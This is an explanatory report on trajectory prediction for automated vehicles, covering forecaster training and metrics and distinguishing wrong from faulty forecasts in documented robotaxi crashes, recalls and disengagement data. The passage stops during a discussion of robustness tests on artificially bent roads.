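# Wrong motion forecasts for road users, and how to tell a plausible forecast from a faulty one

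## What a motion forecaster does and how a vehicle uses it

Motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction, means estimating where pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Automated vehicles need it because braking and steering take time, and a car that reacted only to present positions would often react too late. A *motion forecaster* is a learned model that takes a map and the recent motion of road users, and outputs the paths they might follow.

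*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual modular design. Perception software turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of tracked objects. The forecaster predicts their future motion. The *planner* uses these forecasts to choose a path for the *ego vehicle*, the automated vehicle that runs this software.

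*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorted the forecasting methods of the time into three groups. Physics-based methods use equations to project present motion forward, pattern-based methods learn typical paths from recordings, and planning-based methods infer a person's goal and work out a route to it. Learned models have since come to lead the benchmarks. Physics-based methods are now used mostly as baselines, and are surprisingly useful in that role.

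### One forecast, from input to use

Suppose a cyclist slightly ahead of the ego vehicle and to its right is riding towards a junction at 4 metres per second. The cyclist may go straight on or turn left, across the ego vehicle's path.

The perception system has followed the cyclist for some seconds and passes a track to the forecaster. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a track records the position, size, heading and velocity of a box around each road user ten times a second. The dataset also includes a map, with lane centres, road edges and crosswalks drawn as chains of points, along with stop signs and the state of the traffic lights. Other datasets contain less; the two Argoverse datasets, for instance, have no traffic lights.

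The first half of the network, the encoder, computes a numerical summary of the scene from these inputs. The second half, the decoder, turns the summary into a handful of alternative future paths, called *modes*, usually with a probability for each. For the cyclist, one mode might go straight on with probability 0.7 and another might turn left with probability 0.3.

A mode is rarely a bare line. Most forecasters put a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around each forecast position, wide where the position is uncertain, so that the whole output is a Gaussian mixture. If $p_k$ is the probability of mode $k$, $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ its forecast position at time step $t$ and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ the spread around that position, the probability density of a future path $y$ is

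$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\left(y_t;\ \hat{y}_{k,t},\ \Sigma_{k,t}\right).$$

The product means that, once the mode is fixed, the deviations at different time steps are independent. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this output a de facto standard. It also reports that many forecasters first produce 64 candidate paths and then cut them to five or six, because planning takes more computation with every added mode of every road user.

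The planner solves an optimisation problem to find a path that makes progress and stays smooth, within the vehicle's physical limits and clear of the regions where other road users are forecast to be. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planners that use only the most probable mode from planners that prepare for several. The first kind would carry on past the cyclist, while the second might hold back until the cyclist's intention became clear.

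The vehicle then repeats the cycle with new observations, which arrived every tenth of a second in Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations. The learned forecasters in those simulations took 19 to 60 milliseconds on average to run on a data-centre graphics processor. With frequent replanning, a poor forecast of where the cyclist will be in six seconds does little harm if a better one replaces it in time.

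The one-way flow from forecast to plan is a simplification, because the cyclist may wait or go depending on what the ego vehicle does. Yao notes that treating prediction and planning as a strict sequence makes a vehicle overly cautious, and that joint methods are getting more attention. The standard benchmarks still mostly evaluate forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan.

### Training on recordings

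Engineers don't need to write down the right answers to train a forecaster, because recordings already contain them. They cut each recording at some moment, feed in what came before, and use the path the road user then took, the *recorded future*, as the reference. Ettinger and colleagues produced their tracks with software that ran after the drive and could use later sensor frames to clean up earlier ones. A vehicle in traffic doesn't have those later frames yet, so its tracks are noisier.

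Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence* that each scene has only one recorded future, even where yielding or proceeding, turning or going straight, might all have been valid. Suppose a forecaster outputs a single path and is trained to minimise squared error at junctions where half the cyclists turn left and half go straight. Its error is lowest when it predicts the average of the two paths, a diagonal that no cyclist rides. Allowing several modes does not automatically help. Wu and colleagues explain that if training simply maximises the mixture probability above, the modes often collapse into near-copies of one another.

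The common remedy is a *winner-take-all* loss. For each training scene, the procedure finds the mode nearest to the recorded future, $k^*$, and adjusts only that one:

$$k^*=\arg\min_k \lVert \hat{y}_k-y\rVert,\qquad L=-\log p_{k^*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathcal{N}\left(y_t;\ \hat{y}_{k^*,t},\ \Sigma_{k^*,t}\right).$$

The first term of $L$ raises the winner's probability, and the second pulls its path towards the recording. The other paths don't move, so they can still match other scenes. Over many junctions, one mode comes to represent cyclists who turn and another those who go straight. Wu and colleagues show that the best position for a mode under this loss is the mean of the recorded futures assigned to it, so the procedure is closely related to k-means clustering.

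Like k-means, it also tends to split one cluster into several. A left turn may be spread over ten slightly different modes, each with a small probability, even though together they are the most likely outcome. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by reducing the 64 candidates of a forecaster called Wayformer to five. When they kept the five most probable, the nearest of them ended on average 8.3 metres from the recorded end point. When they merged neighbouring candidates instead, the average distance fell to 3.1 metres. The candidates were the same in both cases, so the poor result came from the probabilities, which is a problem for any planner that relies on them.

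Newer methods keep the basic idea but fix parts of it. Zhou and colleagues' system generates modes one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, which discourages duplicates. It won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) still trains the paths by winner-take-all, but it trains the probabilities with a softer loss that gives some credit to every mode that ends near the recorded path.

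### Scoring a forecast

The usual yardstick is *displacement error*, the distance in metres between a forecast position and the recorded one at the same instant. Averaged over the whole path it gives the average displacement error (ADE), and at the last time step the final displacement error (FDE):

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{k,t}-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k=\lVert \hat{y}_{k,T}-y_T\rVert.$$

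For a forecast with several modes, benchmarks take the best of $K$:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\mathrm{ADE}_k,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\mathrm{FDE}_k.$$

$K$ is usually 1 or 6, and where a forecaster outputs more modes than that, only the $K$ most probable count. The *miss rate* is the share of $N$ forecasts in which none of the $K$ modes ends close enough to the recorded future:

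$$\mathrm{MR}_K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_K^{(i)}>\delta\right].$$

Argoverse 2 sets $\delta$ at 2 metres. Waymo's benchmark uses separate tolerances along and across the direction of travel, and both grow with speed and with how far ahead the forecast extends.

Take the cyclist again, with positions in metres (forward, left) and a horizon of three seconds. The cyclist in fact turns left.

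| Time ahead | Recorded future | Straight mode (0.7) | Error | Left mode (0.3) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 s | (8, 1) | (8, 0) | 1 | (7.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 s | (9, 4) | (12, 0) | 5 | (9, 5) | 1 |

The straight mode has an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 5 metres, and the left mode has an ADE of 0.5 metres and an FDE of 1 metre. With $K=2$, the forecast has a minADE of 0.5 and a minFDE of 1, and counts as a hit. With $K=1$, only the straight mode counts, so the same forecast scores 2 and 5 and is a miss. Argoverse 2 also reports Brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p_k)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p_k$ is the probability given to the best mode, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) sets out. In this example, the Brier-minFDE is 1 + 0.49 = 1.49. We can't tell from any of these scores whether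 0.3 was a fair probability for the turn, because the cyclist took only one path.

The *constant-velocity baseline* would also produce the straight mode in the table. This baseline repeats the last observed step, $\Delta = y_0 - y_{-1}$, so that $\hat{y}_n = y_0 + n\Delta$. It needs no map and no training. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) reports an average ADE of 0.39 metres for it on the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, against 0.44 and 0.45 for the two best neural networks that output a single path. Specialised networks have since achieved lower errors than the baseline on the same recordings, as the comparisons in *TrajEvo* (2025) show.

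For vehicles, the baseline does much worse over long horizons. Ettinger and colleagues report an average error of 11.0 metres over eight seconds, against 1.34 for their best learned model, but the learned model had six attempts to the baseline's one, and the test set was weighted towards road users who do not move at constant velocity. Bouzidi and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave a simple kinematic forecaster six modes as well, by varying its turning and braking, and tested it on data that none of the learned models had trained on. Its minADE was 1.85 metres, against 0.57 to 0.69 for the three full-size learned models. The learned models were still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison.

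How well a constant-velocity forecast compares with other methods depends on the traffic. *PRISA* (2026), a project that monitors intersections with roadside lidar, found constant velocity competitive over 2.4 seconds, because most of the paths there were straight. A low average error on such data is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a cyclist's turn.

### Wrong, plausible and faulty forecasts

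Whether it was a mistake to expect the cyclist to go straight depends on what there was to see beforehand.

Suppose the cyclist had ridden straight near the kerb at constant speed, then swung left without warning. A forecast whose modes all run straight is a *wrong forecast* because it misses what happened. It is also a *plausible forecast*, one that a competent observer with the same information could reasonably have made.

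Now suppose that over the last two seconds the cyclist had slowed from 6 to 4 metres per second and drifted towards the middle of the road, and the map showed a left turn ahead. A forecast with no left-turn mode would be a *faulty forecast*, because the available information did not justify it. It would still be faulty if the cyclist changed their mind and rode straight on, even though the displacement error would then be close to zero and the forecast would count as a success on a benchmark.

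The forecast in the table was wrong in its most probable mode and right in its second, so calling a forecast "wrong" always requires stating which modes count. "The same information" also needs a definite meaning. If the cyclist had raised an arm, a human driver would have seen it, but the input to a forecaster that receives only boxes and velocities would not have included it. The forecast may be plausible given that input, even though the vehicle as a whole failed to use an obvious signal. Rudenko and colleagues record that some methods use head orientation or body pose, which narrows the gap between the forecaster's input and what a driver can see.

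A plausible forecast is not necessarily safe to drive on. Rudenko and colleagues assume that people move in a non-erratic and goal-directed way, and call this assumption typical because the problem would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed. A drunk cyclist doesn't fit this assumption, but the planner may still need to leave that cyclist some room.

These are working definitions, as the field has no agreed ones. Zhou and colleagues call a future plausible if it could validly follow from the same past and map. Yao uses the word more for traffic scenes that look realistic, with smooth and physically consistent motion. For example, a smooth path straight ahead for a cyclist who has almost started to turn is plausible in Yao's sense but not in Zhou's.

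### Datasets and the state of forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Yao's comparison of three large public datasets shows how much the task varies between them.

| Dataset | Scenes | Past given | Future to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 (2019) | 324,000 | 2 s | 3 s |
| Argoverse 2 (2021) | 250,000 | 5 s | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion (2021) | 576,000 | 1.1 s | 8 s |

Several other datasets are often used in the literature. nuScenes includes the raw sensor data, and INTERACTION consists largely of drone recordings of dense encounters. Shifts focuses on *distribution shift* (differences between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use), while nuPlan is a benchmark for planners. ETH and UCY, which together contain fewer than 2,000 pedestrians, remain the standard small test for pedestrian forecasting.

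The leading forecasters now perform similarly on Argoverse 2. With six modes, Xu and colleagues report a minADE of 0.61 and 0.63 metres for the rival systems DeMo and DONUT, a minFDE of about 1.17 metres, and miss rates of 13 and 14 per cent. Their own system performs at about the same level. MTR, a widely used forecaster from 2022, has a minFDE of 1.44 metres in the same comparison. These gains are modest, and Bouzidi and colleagues put the spread across the top 100 entries at under 15 centimetres. When only the most probable path counts, the three leading systems end between 3.7 and 4.1 metres from the recorded position after six seconds, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Most of the accuracy in the six-mode figures therefore depends on picking the best mode after the outcome is known.

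Benchmarks also differ from use on the road. As *SHARP* (2026) notes, the standard tests score one forecast per scene, made at a single moment, whereas a vehicle forecasts continuously and has to cope with forecasts that fluctuate from one moment to the next.

Developers are borrowing from language models. Waymo's MotionLM represents a path as a sequence of small motion steps and predicts the next step as a language model predicts the next word. Vanhoucke reports in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that performance improves with larger models, more data and more computation at run time.

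A larger change to the chain is end-to-end driving, in which a single system is trained to turn sensor input into the ego vehicle's path or controls. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, show that the label "end-to-end" covers very different designs. UniAD, for example, keeps forecasting as an explicit task inside the network and trains it to support planning. Yao finds that competitive end-to-end systems typically do the same. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths for the vehicle, and a separate onboard layer that checks those paths.

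Other designs output no separate forecast. The early camera-to-steering networks went directly from image to control. Some recent planners represent the future only as internal numbers, and some vision-language-action models, which combine camera images and text, output driving actions directly. Such a model may well have predicted the cyclist's turn internally, but it outputs no path for the cyclist to compare with the recorded one, so engineers have to validate it with other evidence, mainly how it drives.

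## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong forecasts

The public rarely learns of a wrong forecast unless the vehicle crashes. In the United States, two federal agencies then publish documents that show at least part of what the software forecast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and determines their probable causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives recall filings from manufacturers. Because the company owns the fleet, a recall of robotaxi software does not send vehicles back to a garage. In all four crash recalls examined here, the company had installed corrected software before it filed.

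Five crashes between 2018 and 2025 are documented well enough to examine whether the forecast was faulty or merely wrong. In Tempe, and in the collisions with a bus and with a towed pickup, the vehicle had already detected motion that contradicted the forecast. In the other two, the answer is less clear because another driver could still have acted as forecast or not.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

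One evening in March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph, and she died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) has the fullest record of the forecasts behind any of the five crashes.

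Uber's software classified each tracked object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It gave most objects a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate possible paths. If the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still project their velocity forward as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

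It never classified this woman as one.

| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
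| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and on its path |

She was crossing from left to right, but the system predicted that she would either stand still or travel alongside the SUV. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence of where she was going. At 1.5 seconds, the planner prepared to steer right around what it treated as a stationary object, but she was walking in that direction. That path was no longer open 0.3 seconds later.

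Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the system to suppress emergency braking for one second and then brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By the end of that second, hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

These forecasts were faulty. The vehicle had been detecting her for four seconds before it first placed her in its lane, but its software discarded that record. Some forecasts therefore relied on a single position, which can't show which way an object is moving. Even the constant-velocity baseline would probably have predicted that she would enter the SUV's path if it had received an unbroken track. The NTSB also notes that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is not unusual on a city road.

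According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. Uber also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. By Uber's account, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

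This replay doesn't show how much keeping the history helped, because the new version contained other changes too. A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough by itself, since the old software could already project a pedestrian's velocity.

The forecast was one of several failures in the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the vehicle's operator, who was looking at a phone, failed to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

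### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, which at first had both sections in view. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front one, and then the bus slowed down.

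In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise explains that the software wrongly assumed the hidden front section of the bus was still moving forward, and expected the rear section to follow it. The car therefore braked too late. According to Cruise, the error could occur only if the car first saw both sections, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of that.

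This is the clearest faulty forecast of the five. The rear section was in full view and slowing, but the forecast gave more weight to a guess about the front section, which the car could no longer see. Cruise calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The software's detailed model of a bus made the forecast worse, because a simpler forecaster that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle could at least have used its falling speed. Frequent replanning apparently didn't help, because the new forecasts relied on the same assumption about the front section.

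Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. It describes the problem as exceptionally rare, partly because its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. But the code responsible had only been in use since 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Many of those miles may have been driven before then, and any that were can't show how often this fault would cause a crash. Cruise also ran extensive simulations, which are better evidence of how often it would, but did not publish the numbers.

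### Waymo and the towed pickup, December 2023

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane beside it, where a Waymo vehicle approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries.

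According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's axle that was rearmost in the direction of travel were turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and off to the side instead of trailing straight behind the tow truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

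Waymo hasn't disclosed what path its software forecast. Cars normally move in roughly the direction they point, so the software may have forecast that the pickup would drive out of the lane or swing back into line behind the truck. Either forecast was probably faulty. The arrangement was strange, but the pickup simply kept travelling along the road at the same angle. A driver coming up behind it could expect that to continue without understanding why the pickup was at that angle. This judgment is uncertain mainly because Waymo hasn't published how long its vehicles had the pickup in view.

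Vehicles that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, as in the second collision, whereas a second human driver might have judged the scene differently from the first. Waymo's filing covers software from March 2022 onwards, so the fault may have existed for up to 21 months before a vehicle met the situation that exposed it. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

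### Cruise's left turn, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise's software forecast that this car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering. An emergency function, which Cruise calls the reflexive planner, braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries, which Cruise did not mention in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022).

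Cruise argues that the forecast was reasonable because a car in a right-turn lane normally turns right. The police found the other driver most at fault, but that finding is about who broke the rules of the road. A forecast can still be faulty when the other driver is to blame.

The car's speed was evidence against a right turn. A vehicle that moves at speed $v$ around a curve of radius $r$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. For 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and a fairly generous radius of 15 metres, this gives

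$$a=\frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{17.9^2}{15}\approx 21\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

about twice what ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road. The car could only have turned if it braked hard first. With every moment that it didn't slow down, going straight became more likely. Cruise does not give the car's distance from the junction or how its speed was changing, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence was when the forecast was made.

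A right turn was plausible, but a forecast of only a right turn would have been faulty, because a competent observer would have allowed for a speeding driver who ignored the lane markings. Cruise writes that the system had to choose between two risk scenarios and picked the one with less potential for a serious collision. If one of those scenarios was the car going straight, the forecast was sound and the dispute is about the planner's decision. Stopping in the junction kept the Cruise car out of the path of a vehicle turning right but left it in the path of one going straight.

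Cruise temporarily disabled such left turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area. On 6 July it released new software that, among other changes, improved forecasting in similar conditions. Cruise concluded that this version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It counted one such incident in over 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It filed the recall, which covered 80 systems, after NHTSA suggested a recall as the way to inform the public.

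### Zoox and the creeping car, April 2025

An unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was in a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going. It was presumably steering to pass behind the car. The car stopped to let the robotaxi through, and the two collided. No one was injured.

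In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the lane. By this description, unlike in the other cases, the predicted path was plausible but its probability was too high. Drivers who creep forward often pull out, but some creep forward to get a better view and then wait, so the forecast needed to give stopping a substantial probability.

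A single crash can't show that a forecaster was overconfident. Suppose it gives each of many cars a 90 per cent chance of pulling out, and one in ten stops instead. The forecaster is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, even though it was wrong about the cars that stopped. To show overconfidence, Zoox would need to compare the forecast with many similar encounters. The company mentions simulation and analysis but gives no probabilities or frequencies. Even a well-calibrated forecast would not excuse a manoeuvre that led to a crash whenever the less likely outcome occurred.

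Zoox found that the problem would occur only above 40 mph but doesn't explain why. The forecaster may have behaved differently at high speed, or the same poor forecast may have been harmless at lower speeds because the vehicle had time to correct it. These explanations call for different fixes, and Zoox describes its fix only as a software update. It paused all driverless operations after the crash, resumed them on slower routes two days later, and had updated every vehicle on public roads by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

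### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Wrong forecasts can also make a vehicle brake when it should have kept going. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise lists three possible reasons: a wrong forecast of the follower's path, less precise sensing at close range, and an erroneous reaction to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related. The filing does not break these down by reason, so readers cannot tell from it how many involved a wrong forecast.

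Zoox made a similar recall in March 2025. In San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and moved across behind it. The software, in Zoox's words, "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox test vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle had hit it from behind too.

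These cases show that a company can go only so far in fixing forecasts by making them more pessimistic. A forecaster that gives more weight to dangerous movements would help with a pedestrian like the one in Tempe, but it would also make the car brake suddenly in front of motorcycles more often. Uber had introduced its one-second delay because of sudden braking.

Both companies disputed that they had a defect. Cruise filed at NHTSA's request, to close an investigation open since December 2022, but said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Zoox had initially thought the issues were too minor and too unlikely to count as a defect.

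### Recalls and investigations in 2026

The published 2026 filings on robotaxis list faults other than wrong forecasts. The closest to a forecasting case involves Avride, which tests automated vehicles with an operator on board. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents. It is examining how the vehicles change lanes, respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and respond to stationary objects that partly block that lane. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August.

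According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the vehicles could move sideways into a neighbouring lane without yielding to a vehicle there, and could carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". The phrase resembles Zoox's, but Avride uses it to describe its own vehicle's manoeuvre and never mentions a forecast. Either a bad forecast of the neighbouring vehicle's motion or a planner that left too little room despite a good forecast could produce this behaviour. The remedy restricted lane changes when the system detected a possible conflict, which would help in both cases, so the recall can't count as evidence of a wrong forecast.

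Several other recalls concern how the vehicle read or responded to the scene:

- In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.
- In July, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones at speed, because they failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
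- Also in July, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covered software that might not detect heavy smoke.
- In November, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*.

Nothing published about these recalls identifies a wrong forecast as the problem. A vehicle that misreads a police officer's signal may well then forecast the surrounding traffic badly, but the misreading would be the cause of the bad forecast.

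### What companies disclose

Of the five crashes, only Tempe has a second-by-second record published by an independent investigator. For the other four, the main source is the company whose software failed. These companies had good reasons to investigate carefully, and they fixed the software quickly, but they also chose what to publish. Their filings repeatedly use the words "rare" and "singular", usually without the data a reader would need to check those claims.

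The official form has a field for the cause of the defect, but companies can leave the answer out. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), on the left-turn crash, the cause and the component are both marked "not reported". NHTSA sometimes requires more detail, as in *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), its letter telling Waymo to name and describe the component involved in the towed pickup case. In a filing dated two days later, Waymo named the "5th Generation ADS", meaning the entire automated driving system.

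None of the recall filings on the four robotaxi crashes states whether the fault lay in a learned model or in the hand-written rules around it. The assumption that the rear of a bus follows the front could have come from either. The NTSB's account of Uber's path prediction explains how goals and past positions entered the forecast, but not whether a learned model combined them. Uber's practice of discarding an object's history looks like an ordinary programming decision. The five crashes are therefore good evidence that forecasts in real vehicles can fail dangerously, but much weaker evidence about weaknesses specific to learned forecasters.

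A company's statement that a problem will not recur also needs checking. NHTSA is doing this for a Waymo recall over robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, a problem unrelated to forecasting. The agency opened its query in November 2026, and The Machine Record, an online registry of cases, summarises it. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. No comparable public check exists for the forecasting fixes described above.

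### Disengagement reports

Crashes are too few to show how often forecasting fails compared with other parts of the system. California has a much larger set of records, because companies that test automated vehicles there must report their *disengagements* every year. A disengagement is an occasion when the system or the safety driver ended automated driving.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation. They read every distinct description and sorted it by the function that seemed to have failed. Prediction was the largest category, at about 24 per cent of the reports with a known cause, followed by planning at 21 per cent, and perception and general system faults at 17 per cent each. Prediction's share rose from 19 per cent in 2022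 to 31 per cent in 2023.

The 24 per cent figure is easy to over-interpret because most of it comes from one company. Apple filed 5,982 of the 8,216 reports in 2022 and 3,194 of the 6,562 in 2023. According to Khan and colleagues, prediction accounted for 25 per cent of Apple's reports in the first year and 60 per cent in the second, which works out at roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 reports in the prediction category. Prediction made up only about 2 per cent of all other companies' reports combined.

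The reports are also not enough to conclude that forecasting was a minor problem for everyone else. Zoox attributed about half of its disengagements to prediction, but it filed only 21 reports in 2022 and four in 2023. The companies also counted different things. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed. Human drivers initiated 86 per cent of all the reported disengagements, often as a precaution. A report in the prediction category therefore does not establish that the forecast was wrong, let alone faulty, because the driver may have intervened before the outcome was clear.

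The descriptions give little detail. California provides a free-text field with no standard categories, and companies reused the same phrases so often that only 4 per cent of the reports contained a distinct description. When Khan and colleagues counted each distinct description once, prediction's share fell to about 10 per cent in 2022 and 11 per cent in 2023. This method is also biased, because it gives more weight to companies that vary their wording. Bosch alone supplied 45 per cent of the distinct descriptions in 2023.

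The number of failures attributed to prediction also depends on the categories a study uses. Khan and colleagues review an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 that had no category for prediction. Its largest category was planning, at 35 per cent, and a separate one covered the environment and other road users. A case where a vehicle braked late because it expected a bus to keep moving could have fallen under either.

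## Unfamiliar roads, cities and weather

Crash reports rarely show whether a learned model or a hand-written rule produced a bad forecast. Researchers can find this out in experiments, because they can change the road or the city and run the same model again.

A forecasting model learns whatever regularities lower its error on the training recordings. Some, such as the limit on how sharply a car can turn at a given speed, hold everywhere, but others hold mainly on the recorded streets. On those streets, a car's last two seconds of motion often predict the next three, because a car on a straight road usually keeps going straight and a car halfway round a bend is already turning. A model can therefore score well by extending past motion while making little use of the map. This weakness shows only when a car approaches a bend it has not yet begun to take. If the map contains the bend, a forecast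 that runs straight off the road is faulty.

### Bending a recorded road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, created such situations by altering scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. They rotated each scene so that the vehicle was heading along the x axis, and then moved every point of the map sideways:

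$$(s_x,\ s_y)\ \rightarrow\ (s_x,\ s_y+f(s_x-b)).$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative inputs and $b$ is 5 metres, so the road behind the vehicle and the first 5 metres ahead keep their recorded shape. Other vehicles shift along with the road. Bahari and colleagues used three versions of $f$, with the settings below as illustrations:

- **Smooth turn:** $f_{\text{turn}}(x)=\alpha_2x^{\alpha_3}$ up to a length $\alpha_1$, after which the road runs straight in its new direction. With $\alpha_1=10$, $\alpha_2=0.002$ and $\alpha_3=3$, the road has moved 2 metres sideways after 10 metres and points about 31 degrees away from its old course.
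- **Double turn:** $f_{\text{turn}}(x)-f_{\text{turn}}(x-\beta_2)$, which adds an opposite turn a distance $\beta_2$ later. With the same numbers and $\beta_2=10$, the road ends up parallel to its old course and 6 metres to the side.
- **Ripple:** $\gamma_1(1-\cos(2\pi\gamma_2x))$. With $\gamma_1=6$ and $\gamma_2=0.017$, the road swings 12 metres to one side and back every 59 metres.

If a bend were too tight for the vehicle's speed, leaving the road would be the right forecast. Friction limits the sideways acceleration $v^2/R$ to $\mu g$, where $R$ is the radius of the bend, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ gravity. The highest speed at which a vehicle can stay on the road is therefore

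$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}.$$

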